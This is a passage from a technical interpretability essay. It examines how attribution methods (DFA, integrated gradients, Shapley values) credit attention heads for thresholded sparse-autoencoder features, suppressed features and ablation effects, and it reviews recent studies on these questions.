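F wins with an activation of 5. DFA gives A a credit of 3 and B a credit of 2. IG gives the same credits because F stays ahead of G along the whole straight path, so there is no jump for IG to miss. For the Shapley value, A adds 0 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, while B adds 2 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second. The averages are 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B, so B now gets more credit than A.

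Head A supplied more of F's score than B did, but it reduced F's lead over G by one unit. F would have won without A but lost without B. This couldn't happen with the other threshold rules, where the activation depends only on the sum of the contributions to the feature. Here it also depends on the heads' contributions to G.

A head's DFA credit and its Shapley value can even have opposite signs. Suppose A adds 1 to F and 4 to G, and two other heads, B and C, each add 2 to F alone. F again wins by 5 to 4. DFA gives A a credit of 1, but A's Shapley value is −1/3, because adding A turns F off when only one of the other two heads is present. B and C each have a Shapley value of 8/3.

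IG agrees with DFA in these examples only because every score starts at zero and grows in proportion. Suppose that in the two-head example a third feature has a fixed score of 4.5 from its bias. F then overtakes it nine tenths of the way along the path. IG computed from ordinary derivatives attributes 0.3 to A and 0.2 to B, and leaves the other 4.5 units unattributed.

Competition also makes the Shapley value harder to compute. A table of possible sums no longer works, because two sets of heads can produce the same score for F but different scores for its rivals. An autoencoder with 32,768 features that reads 12 heads requires about 134 million scores per token, one for each feature and each set of heads. This is feasible for a few tokens, but a JumpReLU feature needs only 4,096 additions. An autoencoder trained with BatchTopK avoids the problem if it switches to a fixed threshold after training.

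### How often does the selection change?

How much this matters in practice depends on how close the competition usually is. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measures this with a quantity called the margin, which is how far a feature's score must move, with all other scores held fixed, before the feature turns on or off:

margin of a selected feature = its score − max(highest unselected score, 0)

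margin of an unselected feature = its score − max(lowest selected score, 0)

A feature is selected exactly when its margin is positive. In the two-head example, F has a margin of 1 and G has a margin of −1. For JumpReLU, the margin is the score minus the threshold, and for ReLU it is the score itself.

Li studied five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for the small language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. The two autoencoders in each pair read the residual stream at consecutive layers, and each selects 16 or 32 of 32,768 features. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li zeroed the active features at the earlier layer one at a time and recomputed the features at the next layer.

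Zeroing a single feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Reducing the feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. At the median, the activation of such a feature moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its score.

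Li also tested a pair of ReLU autoencoders. Zeroing a feature moved some other feature across zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only 5% of the squared change, since a ReLU feature that has just turned on has an activation close to zero. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ReLU autoencoders were also trained with a different library and on less text. But the result is convincing because the mathematics predicts a difference of this kind.

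### Selecting again

An attribution graph can predict the effect of such an intervention by using derivatives to estimate how each feature's score will change. The standard method adds the estimated changes to the features that were already selected and leaves all the others at zero. Li proposes a "margin graph", which adds the changes to every feature's score and then applies TopK again.

Li measures error as the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. When a feature was zeroed in one Pythia-70M pair, repeating the feature selection lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. For the ReLU pair, the standard method was already accurate, and the error fell from 0.075 to 0.022.

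The improvement comes mainly from rerunning the competition among features. As a check, Li kept every feature's estimated score but compared it with the old cutoff. This gave a median error of 0.516 on the same Pythia-70M pair across three sizes of intervention, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. A feature can become active because its own score rises or because a rival's score falls, and the old cutoff misses the second case.

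IG benefits from the same step. Li estimates the change in the scores by averaging derivatives along the path of the intervention, then selects features. With five points on the path, the median error on this pair was 0.000028. This order also avoids losing the jumps, because the scores change smoothly, so integrating their derivatives captures the full change, and the selection rule then produces the jumps exactly. However, the calculation predicts activations rather than dividing credit, so it doesn't settle how to share each jump among the heads.

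The advantage of the margin graph shrinks as more features are removed together:

| Features zeroed together | Original selection kept | Margin graph | IG with five points, then selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.0034 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.1237 |

When all 16 features this autoencoder selects are removed, the margin graph does worse than the standard method. Its derivatives come from before the intervention and describe the model poorly after such a large change. Selecting again from inaccurate scores can then turn on the wrong features at full strength. In autoencoders that Li trained, which select 32 features, the margin graph was still ahead when 16 were removed, by 0.458 to 0.551.

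There is also little reason to use the margin graph for a handful of interventions. On a GPU, predicting 48 of them took 10.3 milliseconds, while recomputing the layer exactly took 2.9 milliseconds.

### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

Li tested whether more accurate predictions of activations also give more accurate predictions of the model's behaviour. The test used subject-verb agreement prompts, in which a singular subject is followed by a plural noun or the reverse, and the next word is a verb such as "is" or "are". Li scaled down one feature at a time and recorded how the model's preference for the correct verb changed. Li then wrote each method's predicted activations into the model at the next layer and compared the resulting change in preference with the recorded one.

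| Activations written into the model | Mean error in the verb preference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was almost twice that of the standard graph, and larger than the error from predicting no change. But even the exact activations gave poor results, so inaccurate predictions can't be the main reason for the margin graph's large error.

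Li's explanation is based on the reconstruction error, the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Suppose a small intervention makes G overtake F. The reconstruction loses F's decoder direction and gains G's, each at about the size of the cutoff, although the model's vector has barely moved. The reconstruction error must therefore change by nearly the opposite amount. In Li's TopK pairs, the decoded change from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's vector. The test kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, so nothing cancelled the excess. The standard graph did better because it does not include swaps between features.

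A second experiment supports this. Li predicted features two layers ahead by passing the change through the features of the middle layer. Even with exact activations there, the median error was 0.996, about as bad as predicting no change. When Li kept the prediction in the residual stream until the last layer, the error was 0.053.

Which features are selected also depends partly on randomness in training. Li trained the same autoencoder from several random starting points and tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's. Using all of the second run's features recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared size, but using only its selected features recovered 47%. Adding back the 10% of unselected features nearest the cutoff closed 73% of that gap. Largely the same features were relevant in both runs, but the cutoff between selected and unselected features fell in different places.

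The test of the model's output covered one task and one pair of autoencoders in a very small model, so the size of the effect may not generalise. The explanation is more general, because it follows from how TopK works whenever one feature replaces another that has a different decoder direction.

### From features to heads

Li intervened on features rather than attention heads, so we can't use the 74% to 89% to estimate how often removing a head changes the selection. A head's output can be much larger or smaller than a single feature's. But margins depend only on scores, whatever changes them, and Li proves that the margin graph is exact when the scores change linearly. That condition holds for an autoencoder that reads the joined outputs of one attention layer. There, we can calculate exactly what a set of heads would produce by adding up their contributions to every feature's score and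 selecting again. We computed each row of the table for F and G this way. Across several layers, the result is exact only for a version of the model with frozen attention and no other nonlinear steps in between. Removing many heads at once, as the Shapley value requires, could then cause the same kind of error as removing 16 features did.

A selected feature's margin is easy to divide among heads as long as the strongest rival stays the same and has a positive score. Each head's share is its contribution to the selected feature minus its contribution to the rival, and any difference in biases is a separate term. This takes only one more dot product per head than DFA. In the two-head example, A's share is 3 − 4 = −1 and B's is 2 − 0 = 2, which sum to F's margin of 1. A therefore counted against F's selection, even though it supplied most of F's score.

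Li's output test matters for interpreting these credits, because a head that switches the winner from G to F can get a large Shapley credit for F's activation while barely changing the vector that later layers receive. The credit then explains why the autoencoder represents the vector with F instead of G, which may make little difference to what the model does next. The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs don't correct for this, because they have no incoming edges. A head therefore gets no credit for changing the reconstruction error, even when that change cancels most of the head's effect on the features.

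## How can heads be credited for a feature that stayed off?

A feature can affect a model's output by staying off. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball", but when the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises. A group of "can't answer" features, active by default when a user asks a question, promotes the apology. When the name is familiar, features for known entities suppress this group. The answer "Basketball" therefore depends partly on the "can't answer" features being off or nearly off.

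Ameisen and colleagues point out that to explain why a model makes up an answer, we may need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. Their attribution graphs can't show this by default because they include only active features, and head loadings have the same limitation.

The name comes before the reply, and only attention heads move information between tokens. So if the name keeps a "can't answer" feature off at the start of the reply, at least one head must have carried information from the name to that position.

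### A feature with one head for it and one against

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a bias of −1 and reads from two heads. Head A carries the information that a user has asked a question, and contributes 3. Head B carries the information that the name is familiar, and contributes −4. These invented numbers illustrate how each method handles suppression.

| Heads present | Score | Activation |
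|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | −5 | 0 |
| A and B | −2 | 0 |

With both heads present, the feature is off. Removing B turns it on with an activation of 2, while removing A changes nothing.

If we apply DFA to the score of an inactive feature, it gives A a credit of 3 and B a credit of −4. These credits correctly show that the heads oppose each other. But B would also get −4 if A contributed nothing, and then the feature would stay off even without B. A negative credit therefore doesn't show that a head kept the feature off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about the weights between transcoder features. These weights leave out the target feature's threshold, so a positive weight doesn't show that one feature makes another fire.

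Integrated gradients (IG) with a zero baseline gives both heads zero credit. As IG scales the heads' outputs from zero to their full values, the score falls from −1 to −2 and never crosses the threshold. The activation stays at zero, so there is no change to divide between the heads.

The Shapley values are 1 for A and −1 for B. A raises the activation by 2 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, while B lowers it by 2 only if A has already been added. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives the same credits because each of its two groups contains a single head. These credits show the conflict between the heads, which IG misses, but they don't show how strongly B suppresses the feature. B gets −1 whether it contributes −2, which is barely enough to keep the feature off, or −20.

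### The baseline decides the answer

IG gave neither head any credit because its baseline sets both heads to zero. This removes B's suppression, but it also removes the input from A that would have activated the feature.

Suppose we use the Batkin prompt as the baseline instead. A still contributes 3 there, but B contributes 0, so the feature has an activation of 2. Only B changes between this baseline and the Jordan prompt, and the score falls from 2 to −2. The feature is active for the first half of the path, so IG multiplies B's change of −4 by 1/2, which gives B a credit of −2 and A a credit of 0. The Shapley value gives the same credits because only B changes.

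Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" If we want to know why the model answers about Jordan but not about Batkin, the Batkin prompt is the natural choice. It should match the Jordan prompt in everything except the name, because any other difference also gets credit. For example, if the Batkin prompt were worded so that A contributed 5, the activation there would be 4, and IG would split the change of −4 into −4/3 for A and −8/3 for B. A would look like a suppressor, but its negative credit would mean only that it pushes the feature up less on the Jordan prompt than on the Batkin prompt. Checking the sign of A's contribution on the Jordan prompt would prevent this misreading.

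When there is no obvious contrasting prompt, we can compare against zero, each head's average output, or its output on a randomly chosen text. Suppose half the texts mention a familiar name and half an unfamiliar one. A contributes 3 on every text, while B contributes −4 on half of them and 0 on the rest, for an average of −2. The table gives the credits for A and B on the Jordan prompt.

| Baseline | A and B at the baseline | Activation there | DFA | IG | Shapley value |
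|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, −4 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Batkin prompt | 3, 0 | 2 | 0, −4 | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Average | 3, −2 | 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Random text | 3, and either 0 or −4 | 2 or 0 | 0, −2 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

With the average as the baseline, neither IG nor the Shapley value shows the suppression, because B's average of −2 is already enough to keep the feature off. Using random texts as baselines does show it, and Sundararajan and Najmi call the Shapley version of this method Random Baseline Shapley. The −1 is the average of −2 against texts with an unfamiliar name and 0 against texts with a familiar one. Reporting the two groups separately would be more informative than reporting the average, and would also show which texts make good contrasts.

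A contrast can also give negative credit to a head that isn't suppressing anything. Suppose that on some other prompt A and B both attend to the wrong token and contribute 0. A gets −2 compared with the Batkin prompt, but the feature is off because it lacks support. To explain this, we would need to know why A attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues can split a head's attention scores into pairs of features, including pairs that reduce attention to a token, but they still have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand.

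### Which silent features are worth asking about?

All of this assumes we already know which inactive feature to study. Swain and Dutta (2026) report in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that about 99% of transcoder features are inactive on any given prompt in the five models they tested. Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they suspect it matters, but they note that this loses some of the benefit of exploring without a hypothesis.

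They found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts with known and unknown names, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They expect this strategy to be important in future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies attribution to pairs of prompts using 425,984 autoencoder features in a Gemma model. Only features whose activation differs between the two prompts can get credit, which leaves about 10,700 to 31,100 per pair, or 2.5% to 7.3%. That is still too many to read through, and many of them may be active on both prompts and differ only in strength. The comparison also misses any feature that is off on both prompts, so it depends on guessing a contrast that turns the relevant feature on.

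In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) use contrasts in the other direction, starting with a chosen unit and looking for what suppresses it. An image classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout. Attribution on a photograph of a setter can't reveal this, because the other snout isn't in the picture. Hesse and colleagues therefore calculate attributions for the "Irish setter" output on pictures of other breeds, where such a snout gets negative credit. They also search for images that minimise a neuron's value before the activation function.

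For heads, the equivalent is to run DFA on many prompts where a feature is off and look for large negative contributions. Hesse and colleagues warn that attributions can be noisy, so a negative attribution doesn't prove that the model relies on the absence of something. DFA within one attention layer is exact, but we still have to check whether the feature would turn on without the head.

### One ablation away

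Ameisen and colleagues suggest another possible search, for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. It needs no contrasting prompt. If a feature reads a single attention layer and the baseline is zero, we can do this search without running the model again. We subtract one head's contribution at a time from the score and check whether the result passes the threshold. In the example, subtracting B's −4 from −2 gives 2, which passes.

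This search misses features with redundant suppressors. If a third head, C, also contributed −4, the score would be −6, and removing either B or C would still leave the feature off. We can find these features by adding only the positive contributions to the bias, which gives −1 + 3 = 2. This is the highest score that any set of heads in the layer could produce, so the test finds every feature that would turn on if some of them were removed. It would probably also find many irrelevant features, because small positive contributions from a dozen heads can together push the score over the threshold.

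Suppression by many components seems to occur in practice. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment on Gemma 3 27B that adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. "Gate" features promote the default answer, "No", and the injection suppresses them. For the most important gate, the researchers reset all the upstream features they had identified as suppressors to their values without the injection, so the baseline was a contrasting run rather than zero. The gate's activation rose from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. But there were hundreds of thousands of candidate suppressors, and resetting the top-ranked ones had only modest effects on how often the model detected the injection.

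The same researchers found no single attention head that mattered. They trained classifiers on the residual stream before and after each of 50 heads to predict whether the model would detect a concept. Adding a head's output lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead finds a small circuit of individual heads that recurs across three model families.

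Both results could be right. A classifier tests whether a head makes the outcome easier to predict, not how much the head contributes to a gate's score. Several heads could also have the same effect, so that none matters much alone. Applying DFA to the gate's score, using the run without the injection as the baseline, would test the heads' direct role in the suppression.

### Distance to the threshold

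We could also look for features whose scores are just below the threshold, since a small change would turn them on. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, examined such scores by adding adjectives to a noun, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". The adjectives typically turned off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. Among the many that had also been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had scores close to zero on the noun, and only a few had strongly negative scores. Bolik and colleagues interpret near-zero scores as weak alignment with the feature, and strongly negative ones as suppression.

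But a score is a total, so it can be the same whether a feature lacked support or had support that another head canceled. With a bias of −1, contributions of 3 and −2 give a score of 0, and so do contributions of 1 and 0. Only the first case has a negative head, and removing it would turn the feature on. The 80% figure therefore shows that most of these features were near the threshold, but heads may still have suppressed some of them. Dividing each score among the heads would help separate the two cases.

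Searching near the threshold also misses the most strongly suppressed features. If B contributed −20, the "can't answer" feature would score −18 and be missed, even though only B was keeping it off. Many features near the threshold may be there only because of noise.

Swain and Dutta use a single score to find features that influence whether a model declines a request. They multiply how well the residual stream aligns with a feature's encoder, how strongly active features suppress the feature, and how often turning it off changes the model's response. They can measure the last factor only on prompts where the feature is active, so their search leaves out features that never fire in their data. In Qwen3-8B, they started with 35,831 features that fired at least once, out of about 5.9 million, and used statistical filters to choose 50 for testing.

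The experiments support the idea that negative edges identify real suppressors. Multiplying the suppressors' activations by eight lowered the target features' activations by 42% on average, compared with 6% from doing the same to random active features in the same layers.

However, the combined score has two weaknesses. The residual stream already includes what the suppressors wrote, so strong suppression lowers the alignment. In the example, the heads' contributions sum to −1. Swain and Dutta count a feature as suppressed only if its alignment is positive, so they would exclude this one, even though removing B turns it on. They also measure alignment and suppression relative to the average candidate before multiplying them, so a feature far below average on both can get a high score from the product of two negative numbers.

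The method's main limitation for attributing suppression to heads is that its edges multiply one feature's decoder vector directly by another's encoder vector. This leaves out the attention heads that carry information between tokens, such as from Michael Jordan's name to the start of the reply. The method can suggest which silent features to study, but finding the heads that kept them off requires a further step, such as DFA with a contrasting prompt as the baseline.

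## Does the credit predict what happens when a head is removed?

The credit a method gives a head often differs from how much the feature's activation changes when the head is removed, because the effect of removing one head depends on which others remain. We can measure this effect by ablation, which replaces the head's output with its baseline. For a single feature, we can calculate the effect directly, but in a whole model, removing the head may also change the outputs of later heads.

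### Removing one head at a time

In the ReLU version of the running example, with a zero baseline, leave-one-out ablation gives these results:

| Head | DFA | IG, bias fixed | Shapley value | Drop in activation without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 5/6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The drops sum to 5 although the activation is only 2, because the unit that needs both A and B counts toward two drops and the unit that needs all three heads counts toward three.

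DFA comes closest to the drops. It is exact for B and C, and it overstates A's effect only because the activation can't fall below zero. For any active ReLU feature,

drop from removing head h = min(c_h, activation)

Integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value understate all three drops. They cannot overstate a drop when every contribution is positive, because the slope of a ReLU never falls as the score rises. A head therefore has its largest effect when all the others are present, which is the case that leave-one-out ablation measures.

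A jump makes the mismatch with DFA larger. In the JumpReLU version, removing A or B turns the feature off, lowering its activation from 6 to 0, while removing C lowers it by only 1. DFA still assigns 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and C.

### Heads that can replace each other

Suppose two heads, D and E, each contribute 5 to a feature with a threshold of 4. Removing either one leaves the feature firing. If we divide credit only for whether the feature fires, the Shapley value gives each head 1/2. It also gave A and B 1/2 each in the running example, where removing either head turned the feature off. The same credits can therefore describe two heads that are both necessary or two that are each sufficient.

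Whether a head is necessary also depends on whether we measure the feature's firing or its strength. If heads D and E each contribute 5 to a ReLU feature with a bias of −4, the activation is 6, and removing either head lowers it to 1. Each head is therefore necessary for most of the feature's strength, but not for it to fire.

In a layer with 12 heads, there are 4,095 possible combinations of heads to remove. We can use the heads' contributions to predict the activation after any of these removals, but only if we add up what remains and apply the threshold again. In general, no set of 12 credits can predict every outcome by addition alone. In the running example, removing either A or B alone lowers the activation by 2, so each would need a credit of 2, but removing both also lowers it by 2 rather than 4.

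Pairwise interaction terms correct for this. The term for a pair is the effect of removing both heads minus the sum of their separate effects. In the example, the terms are −2 for A and B, −1 for A and C, and −1 for B and C.

| Heads removed | Actual drop | Sum of single drops | Sum including pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 5 | 1 |

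The pair terms make every removal of two heads exact, by construction. Removing all three needs a further term of +1.

The sign of these terms is easy to misread, because a negative term can come from components that depend on each other. A and B have a negative term, and neither works without the other. D and E are interchangeable, and their term for firing is positive, since removing either changes nothing while removing both turns the feature off. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablates attention heads and a set of MLP units separately and then together. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 smaller than the sum of the separate effects, a shortfall of about 24%. The paper interprets this as redundancy, meaning that the two groups overlap, but the negative sign alone doesn't show that.

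The signs reverse if we measure interactions by adding heads instead of removing them. A and B each add nothing alone but add 1 together, so the interaction term is positive. The shortfall in AlphaMed-8B could therefore mean that the heads and MLP units work in sequence, so that removing one group leaves the other with little effect. The shortfall is also a single measurement that, according to the paper, has not been replicated.

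Some models seem to contain interchangeable heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), compares the effect of removing two heads together with the effects of removing each one separately. It describes two heads in layer 22 and one in layer 18 as backups that can substitute for one another. Leave-one-out ablation can make each such head look unimportant.

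Pair terms also can't fully describe effects that depend on three inputs together. Aghilar and colleagues consider a function of three inputs whose output depends on whether an odd or even number of them are on. Knowing only two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, so an index that credits pairs only with what pairs produce gives every pair zero. Other indices spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of 1/4 or −1/4. A single thresholded sum can't compute this function, but it can have an effect that no pair produces. If three heads contribute 2 each and the threshold is 5, the feature fires only when all three are present.

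Measuring interactions can also take a lot of computation. *SPEX* (2025) reports that earlier extensions of Shapley-style methods to interactions handle only about 20 inputs. Its own method handles about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025) applies a related method to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's accuracy on history questions as the outcome. Keeping the heads selected by this method gave higher accuracy than keeping those selected by a purely additive model. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, also accounted for much more of the effect in deeper layers. This is good evidence that additive credit misses part of the effect of removing many heads at once, though test accuracy is a very different outcome from the activation of one feature.

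### The ablation of head 1.6

The most direct test on features used the 450 induction features in GELU-2L that Kissane and colleagues had linked to head 1.6 by decoder weight and behaviour. They replaced the head's output with its average on 5,120 randomly chosen texts and recorded which features were on before and after. The ablation turned off 443 of the 450.

The result supports using decoder weights to find features with one dominant head, but it is weaker evidence of how much of each activation that head supplied. In the running example, removing B turns the feature off, although B supplies only a third of the heads' input.

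As in the search for features that are one ablation away from firing, there was no real need to run the model again, because simple arithmetic gives each new score:

new score = old score − c_h + average c_h

If a feature reads a single attention layer, the contributions and the bias already determine the result of an ablation, so ablation tests only whether the credits are a good summary.

### When later heads compensate

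Ablation can provide new information when a head's output passes through later layers before reaching the feature. Kamath and colleagues found an example while studying why Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally". They chose the heads with high loadings between the two relevant tokens, about 3–10% of all heads. At the "Sally" token, they scaled down the features for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only where those heads compute their attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

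They suspect they had to change so many heads because others compensate, with a head in a later layer starting to attend to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. This fits their explanation, but they left a closer study for later work.

Suppose A in the running example is in an early layer and C is in a later one. With attention frozen, removing A lowers the activation from 2 to 0. If C's contribution rises from 1 to 3.5 when A is removed, the score is −4 + 2 + 3.5 = 1.5, and the activation falls only from 2 to 1.5. Both figures are correct, but the first describes how the feature depended on A given what the other heads did on this prompt, and the second describes what the model would do without A. The credits for the original prompt don't include the change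 in C's contribution, because it happens only when A is removed.

Heads in the same layer can't compensate for one another in this way, because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. The problem therefore doesn't arise for a feature that reads a single attention layer, and it grows with the number of layers between the head and the feature.

### How well does the replacement model predict interventions?

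Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, so their predictions about removals in the original model could fail even if every edge is correct for the replacement. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model. They made the same small change at one token in the original model and its replacement, with attention frozen in both, and compared how the internal vectors changed at each later layer.

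One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the size of the true response, predicting no response would give an error of 1, and a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever its length. The replacement model therefore seems to get the size of the response about right at first, and most of the error comes from its direction.

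The errors compound over later layers, and errors in magnitude can become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is partly because the frozen normalisation factors can't adjust to the change.

They also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores from their graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is encouraging. But it ignores signs, so it is better evidence that the graphs predict which effects are large than that they predict the direction of those effects.

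A successful intervention isn't always evidence for a graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, direct effects between features are "nearly forced" to match the graph, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. A more informative test is whether the effect on one feature carries on to the next as predicted. Removing a head and checking that a feature's score falls by the head's DFA credit is uninformative for the same reason. With TopK features, the margin-graph results showed that even a well-predicted score doesn't establish whether the feature stays active unless we also rerun the TopK selection.

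### Can credit be no better than guessing?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that any complete and linear method, including IG and the Shapley value, can be no better than guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. Their "features" are a model's inputs, which in our case are the heads' contributions. They use "linear" in a narrower sense than our earlier list of axioms, to mean that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's credit must depend only on its own function.

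The theorem concerns someone who sees only an input's credit and must choose between two hypotheses about how the output changes when that input moves slightly, such as that it rises or that it falls. If the person's rule is right with probability at least p for every model that fits the first hypothesis, then for some models that fit the second it is right with probability at most 1 − p. Ignoring the credit and picking the first hypothesis at random with probability p does equally well.

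The proof constructs two models that receive the same credit but behave differently near the actual input. When a model has only one input, a complete method must give that input a credit equal to the change in output from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 3. One function stays at 0 until the input reaches 1, then rises steadily to 2 when the input is 3. Another starts at 0, rises to 3 when the input is 2, then falls to 2 when the input is 3. Both give a credit of 2, but a small increase in the input raises the first output and lowers the second.

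The theorem has two main conditions:

1. The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies outside the range of changes we are asking about.
2. The model could be any of a rich class of functions. Whatever the output does near the actual input, the class must include functions that do this and then bend freely elsewhere.

A known thresholded feature can meet the first condition for small changes, but not for the complete removal of a head, because removal takes the head's contribution all the way to its baseline. So the theorem doesn't explain why IG gives A a credit of 1 when removing A lowers the activation by 2 units. That mismatch comes from the interactions among heads.

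The second condition fails for any known feature because its encoder, bias and threshold rule are fixed, so the class contains only one function. Even if we didn't know the bias, we could rule out the second function above, because a ReLU feature's activation never falls as a contribution rises. If the feature is active, we can also calculate the bias from complete credits. For example, if the contributions sum to 6 and the credits sum to 2, the bias is −4.

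A weaker version of the problem also occurs when the feature is off. With contributions of 3, 2 and 1, a bias of −6.1 and a bias of −20 both give every head zero credit under IG and the Shapley value. Raising C's contribution by 0.2 turns the feature on with the first bias but not with the second. Anyone who knows the bias can see this without the credits.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct check. They show that evaluating a model repeatedly can answer questions that credits can't, though it may take many evaluations. In one illustration with ten inputs, reliably detecting whether small changes affect the output takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. For a feature that reads from 12 heads, the 4,096 quick sums described earlier cover every combination of removed heads.

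The theorem is more relevant when many layers separate the heads from the outcome, since a deep network can be nonlinear in far more ways than a single threshold. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. IG and SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not on the images. This makes sense because the questions were about small changes. For small changes to an active ReLU feature, the gradient is also a better guide than IG's credit per unit.

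### Recent tests on language models

Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP, IG and gradients to credit autoencoder features for a classifier's judgement of whether film reviews were positive. To test those credits, they increased the features' activations one at a time in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and measured how the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

Across 116 features, the size of a feature's credit only weakly predicted the size of its effect. For a small neural network classifier, the rank correlation was 0.28 for both SHAP and IG. The sign of the credit did not predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.16 and −0.05 that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that they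 have found the real causes.

That conclusion is sound, but the design may exaggerate how poorly credit predicts the effects of interventions. The credits explain the classifier, while the interventions test the language model, which may not use the same features. Averaging the credits is also a problem. For the linear classifier, a feature's average credit is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation on the test reviews and on 100 reference reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is probably mostly chance. The classifier's weights alone predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.41, and credits for individual reviews also predicted it better than the averages did.

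Their other experiment changed the text. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP distinguished the features that changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only word expressing sentiment, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The result also fits the earlier finding that these methods have trouble explaining what is absent.

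In their tests of RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues credited whole components for the model's preference between two names. RelP's gains were smaller on attention outputs, partly because ordinary attribution patching was already accurate there. In six of the eight models, the two methods' correlations with activation patching were within 0.04 of each other, and in GPT-2 Small RelP was slightly worse (0.962 against 0.979). RelP helped most in GPT-2 Large, raising the correlation from 0.461 to 0.965, but in Qwen2-7B it raised the correlation only from 0.395 to 0.569. RelP's published rules include freezing attention weights, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't apply that rule in these experiments, so the results don't show how well frozen attention predicts interventions.

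These correlations come from replacing one component at a time, so they don't show whether the credits predict the effect of removing several together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* removes whole sets of highly credited heads and MLP blocks in five models. For most of its six tasks, this lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing the components credited for a different task did almost as much damage. With a version of IG, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points.

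The two methods also selected different components, and their scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Very different assignments of credit can therefore pass a removal test. The same concern applies to heads, though the experiment is limited evidence about them because many of the selected components were MLP blocks. One of the three heads credited on every task in Llama-3.2-3B attends mostly to the beginning-of-text marker. If removing a head turns off a feature, it is worth checking whether the removal also turns off unrelated features that read the same layer.
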